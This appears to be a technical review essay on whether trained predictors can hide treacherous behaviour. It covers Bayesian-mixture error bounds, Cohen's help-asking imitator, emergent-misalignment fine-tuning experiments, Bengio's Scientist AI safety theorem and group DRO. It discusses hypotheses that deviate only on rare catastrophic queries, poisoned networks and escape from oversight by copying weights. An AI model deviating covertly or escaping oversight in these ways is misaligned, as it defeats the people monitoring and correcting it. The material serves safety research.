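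In a 2021 forum discussion of Cohen's work, Christiano, an alignment researcher, and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, also considered where the data come from. Kosoy at first thought that a simulation hypothesis could have an advantage only if we were probably living in such a simulation. She later agreed with Christiano that the hypothesis could explain why the predictor is in a position worth attacking, and so need fewer bits to specify that position. She proposed removing this advantage with a prior that allows many bits for specifying the position without penalty. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining difference between the prior people write down and the right one.

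### The limit on a Bayesian mixture's errors

Suppose a Bayesian mixture averages the predictions of many hypotheses, one of which is the true distribution, with prior weight w. The mixture's total log loss on any sequence exceeds the true distribution's by at most ln(1/w). Its expected divergences from the true distribution therefore add up to at most ln(1/w) over all steps, however long the sequence.

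If w is 2^−100, the limit is 69 nats. The mixture loses 4.6 nats each time it gives only a 1% chance to something that is certain under the truth, so it can make about 15 such errors over all time. Each error requires wrong hypotheses to hold 99% of the remaining weight. The true outcome then rules out those hypotheses, leaving a hundredth of the previous weight. After 15 errors, the remaining weight is 10^−30, or about 2^−100, and the true hypothesis holds practically all of it.

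The bound doesn't limit when the errors occur. All 15 could come after a billion perfect predictions. The measured loss would then be zero until the first error, and the average loss over the whole sequence would be 0.00000007 nats per prediction.

The bound also assumes that the mixture receives the true outcome after every prediction. If developers stop training and nobody corrects the answers, the wrong hypotheses keep their weight and the same error can recur on every similar query.

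In the Scientist AI design, the predictor's target is the Bayesian mixture. If goal-directed hypotheses in the prior introduce errors into that mixture, the predictor could repeat them with zero excess loss. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that developers don't build the prior or choose the data in order to steer outcomes.

A treacherous hypothesis's influence depends on its weight relative to the true hypothesis. Suppose training has eliminated everything except the true hypothesis and some treacherous ones that have made identical predictions so far. In that case, training can't change the ratio of their weights. The table shows what happens if the true answer to one query is certain and the treacherous hypotheses all give the same wrong answer.

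| Weight of treacherous hypotheses relative to the truth | Probability that the mixture gives the wrong answer | Loss on that query, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.69 |
| 99 times | 99% | 4.6 |
| 2^100 times | practically 100% | 69 |

In Cohen and colleagues' theorem on reinforcement learning, altered copies of the true hypothesis that behave normally until some new event can't outweigh the original. Under the standard way of coding programs, where no program is the beginning of another, the copies' weights add up to at most the original's weight. To outweigh the original, a treacherous hypothesis would have to be simpler than it, which is what Christiano's 2016 argument is meant to show.

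### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator designed to handle errors that can come at any time. It learns to act like a human demonstrator in an environment that never restarts. At each step, it takes the hypotheses about the demonstrator that have substantial weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act instead. If the true hypothesis is among these hypotheses and gives a dangerous action no probability, the imitator never takes that action itself, however much weight the treacherous hypotheses have.

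In a simulated example, the imitator recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't fit their tastes. There are 531,441 hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses features such as a Michelin star. In one case, the plausible hypotheses gave a combination of features probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator chose it with only 11% probability. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in about 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit.

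Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks less and less often, that its own actions come to match the demonstrator's, and that events that are extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the imitator does. These results hold if the true hypothesis always stays on the list. The probability of that is at least 1 − α/w, where α sets how unlikely a hypothesis can be and still stay on the list. Setting α to a thousandth of w makes it at least 99.9%.

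The guarantee on questions is extremely loose. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to |A| · α^−3 · (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions. For the restaurant example this is about 2 × 10^50, although the actual sum was at most a few hundred. The theorems also assume that the true hypothesis is one of those considered. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this infeasible in many real settings, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly.

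Cohen announced the work in February 2021 in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Christiano replied with a case in which the imitator has to ask many questions. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and 1,000 decisions, and at each decision 999 hypotheses agree and one dissents. At one of these decisions, the dissenter is the true hypothesis and the other 999 all recommend the same catastrophic action. At every other decision, the dissenter is wrong. Nobody can tell in advance which decision is the dangerous one, so the imitator has to ask every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w instead of ln(1/w).

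An ordinary mixture would make no queries. If the catastrophic decision came first, it would give the catastrophic action a probability of 99.9%. Its loss would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, which is exactly what the bound allows.

Cohen agreed that the number of questions can grow this way but thought the case unrealistic. He guessed that a single paragraph of text would eliminate at least half of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth, so the weight on the truth would rise quickly at first. Once the remaining rivals differ from the truth only in when they would deviate, progress depends on their weight relative to the truth. He expected progress to stay fast if a constant share of them deviated at any given time. That condition is doubtful for capable treacherous hypotheses, which would have reason to deviate very rarely.

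Kosoy suggested a way to ask fewer questions when the demonstrator is deterministic and has two possible actions. Suppose the treacherous hypotheses have a total weight of at most m, and the true hypothesis has a weight of at least δ. The imitator acts if no hypothesis favors the other action, or if the hypotheses favoring one action outweigh those favoring the other by more than m, which treacherous hypotheses alone can't do. Otherwise it asks. At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight, and later ones each eliminate at least one hypothesis. The total is roughly log₂(1/m) + m/δ questions. With m = 2^−95 and δ = 2^−100, that is 95 + 32, or about 130.

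Christiano accepted this for deterministic humans and expected the second term to become (m/δ)² for humans who act at random, or about 1,000 questions in this example. But he thought there was a significant probability that m/δ is 2^100 or more, in which case neither version would be practical.

He also thought that training a neural network is more like searching for the single most probable hypothesis than averaging over all of them, and the ln(1/w) bound applies only to the average. Suppose 999 of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses each make one mistake, at different times. The mixture's total loss is 6.9 nats, because each hypothesis has only part of the weight when it errs. A predictor that follows one surviving hypothesis at a time could be wrong 999 times, if it picked each one just before its mistake.

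### Narrow and general deviation in trained models

Experiments on language models offer some evidence about whether networks learn to deviate selectively. Fine-tuning (further training) on harmful examples from one narrow field can make a model misbehave on many unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, mention a survey showing that experts had not expected it.

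In a follow-up, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and their colleagues tried to produce a model that misbehaves only in one narrow field. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Adding good advice from other fields removed the general misalignment only when there were 12 good examples for every bad one, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

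The researchers trained the model on bad medical advice while using a KL penalty to keep it close to the original chat model on questions and answers they had generated in other fields. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, some models also seemed to have no general misalignment in behavioral tests, but it appeared when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned parameters.

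The researchers then compared narrow and general models in three setups: a single vector added to the network's internal activations, and two sizes of LoRA adapter (a small set of extra trained weights).

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss on the bad medical advice | Lower for the general model, even with each at its best scale |
| Size of the change in parameters | Usually smaller for the general model |
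| Random noise added to the parameters | Loss rose faster for the narrow model |
| Training continued without the KL penalty | The narrow model became generally misaligned |

In the comments, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to decide whether a question is medical, and that log loss heavily penalizes its mistakes. For example, suppose it fails to recognize 2% of medical questions, and on those gives a bad-advice token a probability of 1% where the general model gives 90%. This raises the narrow model's average loss on such tokens by 0.02 × ln 90, or 0.09 nats, relative to the general model's. Another commenter doubted this explanation because language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. The researchers had not yet tested it.

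This result is partly reassuring about deceptive predictors, because a network that must recognize when to deviate is harder to train and less stable than one that deviates everywhere. But training favored the general model because nothing in the medical data penalized misbehavior elsewhere. A predictor trained on a broad range of accurate data is more like the model with the KL penalty, where a deviation must be narrow to keep the loss low. The fine-tuned models had also seen thousands of examples of the bad behavior, which ordinary training on accurate data doesn't supply. Networks are still capable of behaving differently under rare conditions, since researchers can train them to do so.

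Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions without a KL penalty. They varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to find a model with a similar or lower training loss and better behavior on other questions, but found no strong examples. They could also use the original model's internal activations on particular questions to predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to those questions would be. This suggests that how far the misbehavior spreads depends partly on what the network learned before fine-tuning.

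*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad generalization as still contested. It also cites evidence that measured misalignment rates change substantially when different judges score the same outputs, and that these rates don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that differences in response length explained most of the apparent recovery. With the lengths equalized, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

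## How likely training is to produce a dangerous near-optimal predictor

Researchers can train a network to misbehave under narrow conditions by rewarding the misbehavior. But Bengio and colleagues argue that training toward an honest target is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare among all predictors with the same loss, and that the training signal does not favor them. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, announced the work as a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

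### Counting coordinated errors

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) gives an earlier version of the argument, using the board game Go. Suppose a game takes about 100 moves, and at each turn about one possible move in 100 is good enough to beat a reasonable opponent. A random player would then make a good move every time with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Bengio proposes measuring how agentic a system is by the number of bits needed to single out such a winning strategy, which is about 660 here. Predictors that bias their answers to reach a difficult goal would then fill an "exponentially small" part of the space of all predictors.

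The 2026 paper makes the same calculation for the mental-health chatbot, where severe harm requires the Predictor to approve 10,000 dangerous replies. Suppose 1% of predictors with a similar loss make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, a fraction 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000, of them would make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

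The errors are unlikely to be independent, because one network answers all 10,000 queries with the same weights. Suppose one predictor in a million has a flaw that makes it understate this kind of risk everywhere. Then at least one in a million makes all 10,000 errors. Similarly, a Go program trained to copy strong players would make many good moves in a row because of a single underlying skill, even though nobody rewarded it for winning.

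### The safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm H, under the exact Bayesian posterior, by more than A_safe, the limit for the whole deployment. If the background risk is 0.1% and A_safe is 0.1, a dangerous predictor raises the risk above about 0.11%. The definition doesn't depend on why the predictor's answers are wrong.

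They then sort all predictors into loss bands of equal width and define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band when the network's weights are random, before training starts.
- C_bad is an enrichment factor. At every step of training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad times what it was in that band at initialization.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every training step,

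probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad · R_shell

The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is a sum over all bands, where each term is the chance that training has reached the band times the dangerous fraction there. That fraction is at most C_bad times the band's dangerous fraction at initialization, which is at most R_shell. The chances of reaching the bands add up to 1, so the probability is at most C_bad · R_shell.

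For example, suppose that C_bad is 50 and that there are three bands:

| Excess loss | Chance that training is in this band | Dangerous fraction at initialization | Largest dangerous fraction after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.001 | 70% | 10^−9 | 5 × 10^−8 |
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 20% | 10^−8 | 5 × 10^−7 |
| 0.002 to 0.003 | 10% | 10^−7 | 5 × 10^−6 |

The theorem limits the probability of a dangerous predictor to 5 × 10^−6. Calculating each band separately and adding the results gives about 6 × 10^−7, because training is usually in the safer bands.

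The theorem requires only that a finite C_bad exist, and the rest is simple algebra. One always exists if there are finitely many bands and training reaches only predictors that were possible at initialization. For example, we can set C_bad to 1 divided by the smallest nonzero dangerous fraction at initialization. But the bound is then at least 1, so it doesn't limit the probability. The safety case therefore depends on the sizes of R_shell and C_bad. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice, and that they have not formally established a small R_shell for any specific scenario.

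### Training without feedback about consequences

The main reason to expect a small C_bad is that training is consequence-invariant, meaning it never favors a predictor because of what its answers cause in the world. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing among saved versions of a network by measuring their errors after deployment. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and developers can still record what happened after a deployment and add it to the data for a later training run.

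*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), describes training as starting with a randomly initialized network and ending with an ideal disinterested scientist. Neither has goals, so the difficulty is to keep the network from acquiring any during training.

A small example from the 2026 paper shows why feedback matters. A marker moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the forecast the system releases, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is correct once released. A predictor trying to bring the marker to +10 could forecast 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right, and still be correct every time.

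The formal definition of invariance uses relabelings of the future that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. In this example, one such relabeling swaps left and right. A consequence-invariant predictor must give matching answers before and after the swap, so if it forecasts 75% at −5, it must forecast 25% at +5. It therefore can't push the marker toward +10 from both places, but it can still push it toward 0 from both sides, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

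Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. Random initial weights already break this symmetry, so for the trained network they instead require each training update to be as likely as its relabeled counterpart.

The protection applies only to futures that a permitted relabeling can swap, which excludes a harmful future and a harmless one with different prior probabilities. Its strength also depends on how many relabelings the Predictor's query language can express, which the paper calls a "critical caveat" and doesn't analyze. Even perfect invariance wouldn't make C_bad equal to 1, because training can favor dangerous predictors through a property that happens to correlate with danger, such as being easy to learn.

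### A geometric estimate of rarity

Appendix B of the paper estimates how rare dangerous predictors are within one loss band. A predictor's errors can be represented as a vector with one coordinate for each query. In the simplest case, all predictors in the band have error vectors of the same length, and every direction is equally likely. If m of the d dimensions matter for the harm, the predictor's score is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in those m dimensions.

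The average score is m/d. Lemma B.5 limits the probability of a score of at least v, when v is above that average:

probability ≤ exp[−(d/2) · D(v‖m/d)]

Here D is the two-outcome divergence from the earlier sections. With 1,000 dimensions, 10 of them harm-relevant, and a required score of 0.1,

D(0.1‖0.01) = 0.1 · ln 10 + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.99) = 0.1445

Multiplying by 500 gives 72.2, so the probability is at most e^−72.2, or about 4 × 10^−32. The estimate changes quickly when more dimensions matter for the harm:

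| Harm-relevant dimensions out of 1,000 | Average score | Bound on the chance of a score of at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 4 × 10^−32 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 3 × 10^−12 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.00003 |
| 70 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 90 | 0.09 | 0.74 |

In the last row, the exact probability is about 21%. Dangerous predictors are therefore rare only if the harm needs much more error on the relevant queries than an average predictor in the band makes there. The lemma ignores the direction of the errors, although a guardrail fails only if the Predictor understates the risk. If 10,000 errors were each independently equally likely to overstate or understate the risk, all of them would understate it with probability 2^−10,000, or about 10^−3,010. This figure again relies on independence.

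Theorem B.10 replaces the equal-directions picture with a more general bound. Within a band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most

exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + ln N_H − d_B · Ψ_B]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d_B · Ψ_B | Rarity of any one harmful pattern of errors if predictors were spread evenly over the band |
| N_H | Number of different patterns that would cause the harm |
| K_B^μ | Extra weight that the random initialization gives to dangerous predictors |
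| K_B(t) | Extra weight that training gives to them by step t |

The proof adds up the probabilities of the harmful patterns and multiplies the sum by the two enrichment factors. With the 72.2 from the example, a million harmful patterns (ln 10^6 ≈ 13.8), no distortion from initialization and a training term of 20, the bound is e^(−72.2 + 13.8 + 20) = e^−38.4, or about 2 × 10^−17. With a training term of 60, the bound would exceed 1.

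The theorem assumes that training distinguishes between predictors in a band only through features such as gradients, curvature and the optimizer's internal state. Under this assumption, e^(K_B(t)) is the largest factor by which knowing those features could raise the probability that a predictor is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues expect K_B(t) to grow with the number of harm-relevant dimensions and not with the far larger number of queries, but they support this with an informal argument, not a proof.

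### How much of parameter space a trained network occupies

R_shell measures rarity at initialization, but a randomly initialized network almost never has a low loss. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that randomly initializing a small language model, Pythia 31M, would give a network within 0.01 nats of the trained one, measured by average KL divergence. Their estimate was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

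To get this figure, Scherlis and Belrose moved away from the trained weights in random directions until the divergence reached 0.01 nats, then combined the distances into a volume. A simple estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude, because a few very long directions contain most of the volume and random sampling almost always misses them. They reduced the problem by using information the optimizer already stores to sample flat directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

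The volume also depends strongly on the tolerance. For Pythia, it was roughly proportional to the tolerance raised to the power of half the number of parameters, so a tenfold smaller tolerance would reduce it by about 15 million orders of magnitude.

A whole loss band is larger than one network's neighborhood, since very different networks can have the same loss, but even a whole low-loss band is too small to find by sampling random weights in practice. The fraction of networks in that band that are dangerous, weighted by their probability at initialization, is still mathematically well defined.

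By the chatbot estimate, training routinely produces an outcome that has odds of 1 in 10^360,000,000 at initialization. To cancel a rarity of 10^−20,000, training would need to favor dangerous predictors within a band by a factor of 10^20,000. That exponent is about 18,000 times smaller than the one in the chatbot estimate. This comparison isn't evidence that training does favor them, because training mostly moves networks to lower-loss bands, which the theorem allows. But it does show that a tiny fraction of dangerous predictors at initialization is little reassurance without a good argument about C_bad.

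Some evidence suggests that training might neither favor nor disfavor dangerous predictors within a loss band. Under the volume hypothesis, training tends to find the low-loss networks that fill the most parameter space. Under the strongest form of the hypothesis, training samples from a Bayesian posterior over weights. All networks in a very narrow loss band fit the data about equally well, so this sampling would leave the dangerous fraction in the band unchanged, and C_bad would be about 1. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form is probably false for real networks, but they endorse weaker versions.

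They also tested "poisoned" image classifiers, trained to do well on the training set and badly on a separate set of images. The finished poisoned network occupied a smaller volume than an ordinary one, even when measured on images unrelated to the poison set. This fits the idea that hidden failures take extra complexity. But for much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume, and its volume fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps. Training also reached the poisoned network easily, because the loss included a term that rewarded the failures.

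These measurements can't show how many networks near a trained one are dangerous. Scherlis and Belrose measured Pythia's divergence on 20 texts, about 11,000 tokens in all. A network could stay within 0.01 nats of Pythia on those texts and answer rare questions about harm very differently.

### Errors in flat directions

The geometric estimate fails if harm-relevant errors lie along flat directions of the loss, where large changes in a predictor's answers hardly change its loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in Remark B.4, and they require that the loss penalize these errors substantially and that the errors not line up with the flattest, highest-volume directions.

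Log loss gives a reason to expect such alignment. Networks usually produce log-odds, which they convert to probabilities. Near the correct probability p, the curvature of the log loss in log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a 50% event and about 0.001 for a 0.1% risk. The loss is therefore about 250 times flatter in log-odds for the rare risk, and the guardrail in the Scientist AI design compares log-odds.

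Gradient descent also removes errors faster in steep directions than in flat ones. Scherlis and Belrose cite this effect, in a simple quadratic model, as one reason training doesn't sample from a Bayesian posterior. To see how it could affect C_bad, suppose a predictor has errors in 1,000 directions, 990 with curvature 1 and ten with curvature 0.01. All the errors start with the same typical size. After ten units of training time, the errors in the steep directions have shrunk by a factor of 22,000 and those in the flat directions by about 10%. The flat directions then account for 99.998% of the remaining loss.

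Suppose a predictor is dangerous when the ten flat directions account for at least 10% of its loss. Among randomly initialized predictors with the same low loss, at most a fraction of about 4 × 10^−32 are dangerous, as in Lemma B.5. After training, almost every predictor is. C_bad is therefore at least 10^31, even though training used only the slope of the loss and no information about consequences.

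The example assumes that all harmful errors are in the flat directions. In a real network, the directions interact because queries share parameters. Developers can also make the loss steeper for questions about harm by giving those questions more weight, as the 2026 design requires. But the example shows that removing feedback about consequences doesn't by itself keep C_bad small.

### Harms that need few errors or one common error

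The rarity argument applies only to harms that take many errors or very large ones, and the paper leaves other harms out of scope. With the 1% figure from the chatbot example, the dangerous fraction would be 1% for a harm that takes one wrong approval and one in a million for a harm that takes three. Bengio and colleagues list escape from human oversight, for example by copying the system's weights to an external server, among the harms that require coordinated errors. But if an agent could copy the weights in a single action, one wrong approval would be enough.

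A single simple flaw can also produce thousands of errors in the same direction. If a predictor reports the same risk whether the system releases an answer or withholds it, a guardrail that compares the two predictions finds no increase and lets everything through. An untrained network that answers close to 50% to every query has this flaw. Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting near 50% makes dangerous errors less likely, because such an error means reporting a very low risk. This holds for a guardrail with a fixed threshold, but not for one that compares two predictions.

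If such a guardrail checks a dangerous chatbot, most untrained predictors are dangerous. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band, so the bound is useless unless developers leave out the high-loss bands.

Low-loss predictors can have this flaw too. In the earlier example, releasing an answer doubles a risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the predictor reports 0.14% in both cases. The excess loss is about 0.0001 nats per query, so a predictor could make this error on every such query and keep its average excess loss below 0.001 nats. Bengio and colleagues argue that broad errors tend to push a predictor into a different loss band, but the change in loss is slight when the risks are small.

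A shift in the meaning of words would be another single cause of many errors. When an audience member at his 2025 talk asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the system's statements would drift. If "severe harm" came to mean something narrower to the predictor, it would understate many risks at once. The 2026 paper argues that such a shift would usually conflict with the predictor's answers to paraphrases and related questions, which the training objective penalizes. The shift would also have to align with the particular harm.

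### Testing the premises

Bengio and colleagues propose a test that could disprove their assumptions. Developers would initialize and train many predictors independently and record their losses. Red-teamers, who deliberately search for failures, would then look for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands, especially the bands where training ends up. If they found many in one band, R_shell couldn't be as small as claimed. The paper also suggests using physicists' methods for counting a system's states at each energy level, and training with added noise to sample many networks.

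To test C_bad, researchers could compare predictors with nearly the same loss and see whether they can identify the dangerous ones from gradients, curvature or optimizer state. If they can, training could be favoring dangerous predictors through the same features.

According to the paper, such tests can refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare but can't establish it. If red-teamers tested 300 independently trained predictors and found none dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of training runs produce a dangerous one, assuming they would recognize it. Even 300 training runs of a large model would be extremely expensive.

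### Criticism of the wider plan

Much of the public criticism concerns the Scientist AI plan as a whole. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post that predates the theorem, argues that the plan neglects the consequences of success and would lead to the same alignment failures as agentic AI. It also argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and questions the idea of a system that can predict the world but not model itself. The 2026 design partly addresses the last objection, because its Predictor forecasts the effects of its own released answers.

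Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics also doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late because other companies' systems are advancing so quickly. Bengio responds that the new design need not cost more and could be built in stages. He also believes developers can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 paper doesn't cover that extension and leaves safety cases for such agents to future work.

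### Training to the limit

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Appendix A gives a simpler result that doesn't use it. As training continues, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior, so its guardrail approaches the one that the exact posterior would produce. If that ideal guardrail keeps the total rise in log-odds within A_safe, so does the trained one in the limit. The result also requires, though the paper doesn't say so, that no answer sits exactly at the guardrail's threshold, where the smallest error could reverse the decision.

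Developers can't use the limit result to determine how much training is enough. In principle, they could stop once the excess loss was too low for any predictor to cause the harm. In the chatbot example, the errors added about 0.00007 nats to the average log loss. If that was the smallest increase that could cause the harm, no predictor with a smaller excess would cause it. But estimates of the loss floor are far too uncertain for developers to know when training has reached that point.

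## Training for the worst group instead of the average

Even without knowing the excess loss, developers can reweight the loss so that the same excess leaves less room for error on the queries that matter most.

### Giving high-stakes queries more weight

The simplest method is to draw high-stakes queries more often in training, or to multiply their loss. If the developer gives these queries a share τ of the training weight, the limit on their average excess loss becomes ε/τ instead of ε/ρ, where ε is now the average excess loss under the new weights. With ε at 0.001 nats and τ at 0.1, the limit is 0.01 nats, compared with 1,000 nats for a one-in-a-million set at its natural frequency. A predictor with a divergence of 0.01 nats on a query can still report anything from 0.16% to 3.1% for a 1% hazard.

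The other queries keep 90% of the weight, so the limit on their mean excess loss rises only slightly, to 0.0011 nats. Reweighting doesn't change the ideal answers, because the target has the lowest expected log loss on each query separately. The weights still matter because training stops before it reaches the target, and they affect which errors it removes first.

The 2026 Scientist AI paper requires this kind of weighting (Requirement 5.17). Bengio and colleagues define a set of safety-relevant queries that contains the guardrail's questions about a specified harm, including every query whose released answer could change the probability of that harm. Together, these queries must have at least a share τ_s of the training weight. Queries that a permitted relabeling of the future would swap must also have equal weights, so that the weighting doesn't favor one outcome over another.

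If none of the per-query losses in Bengio and colleagues' objective J is negative, the average loss on the safety-relevant set is at most J/τ_s, in the same units as J. They give no value for τ_s, though, and it doesn't appear in their safety theorem.

### Group DRO

A developer with several high-stakes groups has to decide how much weight each one needs. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, sets the weights during training. Its objective is the largest mean loss in any group:

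minimize over networks: max over groups g of (mean loss on group g)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm for this objective that works on one example, or a small batch, at a time:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Draw an example from a randomly chosen group and compute its loss.
3. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
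4. Change the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose three groups have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. After one update for each group, the weights are 28%, 29% and 43%. If the losses didn't change, ten updates each would bring the weights to 1%, 2% and 97%. In practice the third group's loss falls as its weight grows, which slows the shift.

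Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which moved the weight to the worst groups all at once, was unstable in some settings. Their version adds less than 5% to the training time. They prove that the new algorithm converges when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, which it is not for neural networks.

They tested it on three datasets in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. The CelebA task is to tell blond from dark hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. The MultiNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Each cell of the table gives the average test accuracy, then the accuracy on the worst group.

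| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to convergence | 97.3%, 60.0% | 94.8%, 41.1% | 82.5%, 65.7% |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 97.4%, 76.9% | 94.7%, 41.1% | 82.0%, 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8%, 6.7% | 94.6%, 25.0% | 82.8%, 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2%, 86.0% | 91.8%, 88.3% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

The first two rows are similar on CelebA and MultiNLI because these networks are large enough to fit nearly every training example. Training accuracy was at least 99% even on the worst group. When every group's training loss is close to zero, changing the group weights has almost no effect. The networks still failed on new examples from the small groups.

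Group DRO worked well when Sagawa and colleagues kept the networks from fitting the data perfectly, by stopping early or by penalizing large parameters far more heavily than usual. Some training errors then remain, and the objective affects which groups they fall in. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training got 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, while group DRO got 97.5%. On MultiNLI the penalty didn't help, but early stopping did.

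They also compared group DRO with fixed weights that make every group count equally. With both methods tuned, group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, with 91.4% versus 88.0% on Waterbirds, 88.9% versus 83.3% on CelebA, and 77.7% versus 64.8% on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, fixed weights also did worse than ordinary training, which reached 66.4%.

If the loss is convex, some fixed weights lead to the group DRO solution, though finding them takes as much work as solving the original problem. Without convexity, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which one setting of the parameters keeps both losses at 0.6 or below, but for any choice of weights, the setting with the lowest weighted average loss has a loss of 1.0 on one example. The ε/τ limit still holds for any predictor that reaches a weighted excess of ε, but training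 with fixed weights may not find the predictor with the smallest worst-group error.

### Groups that nobody has named

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Other objectives protect every sufficiently large group without labels.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of queries. It is also the highest average loss that can result from reweighting the queries without raising any query's weight by more than a factor of 1/α. Restricting attention to a group that makes up at least α of all queries is one such reweighting, so the mean loss in that group is at most the CVaR.

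Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study the highest average loss over all distributions within a fixed divergence of the training distribution. With the chi-squared divergence, a group with share α is at most 1/α − 1 away from the full population. The highest average loss within that radius is

min over η of { η + √( E[(loss − η)₊²] / α ) }

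where (loss − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. Losses below the best threshold η have no effect, and larger losses count according to their squares. The formula for CVaR is the same except that the second term is E[(loss − η)₊]/α, without the square and the root.

The square makes the chi-squared objective more sensitive to concentrated error. In each row of the table, the average excess loss is 0.001 nats and α is 1%.

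| Pattern of excess loss | CVaR, in nats | Chi-squared objective, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 on every query | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 on 1% of queries | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 on 0.01% of queries | 0.1 | 1.0 |

This sensitivity can require much more data. Duchi and Namkoong prove this for divergences that grow like the k-th power of the change in probability, where smaller values of k allow more extreme reweightings. Halving the estimation error takes about four times as many examples for chi-squared, where k is 2, and about 32 times as many for k = 1.25.

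Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used a chi-squared objective to protect groups of users whose membership the developer doesn't know. They were concerned that a product which works badly for a minority drives those users away, so that the next round of training data contains even fewer of them. To test the method, they trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American and standard American English, and 1,000 online workers used the systems to copy out tweets. The researchers then used the workers' survey answers to simulate repeated retraining. The chi-squared objective raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the majority.

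Hashimoto and colleagues warn that outliers can look like a minority group, because both have high losses. Log loss makes this worse, since even a perfect forecast has a high loss when an unlikely event occurs. Suppose a hazard occurs on 1% of a set of indistinguishable queries, and a developer minimizes the CVaR of the observed losses with α = 10%. The worst tenth of outcomes contains every case of the hazard, and those cases make up a tenth of it, so the predictor does best by reporting 10%. With α = 2%, it does best by reporting 50%. Unlike reweighting queries, this changes the ideal answer, because it reweights outcomes.

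### Comparing groups by excess loss

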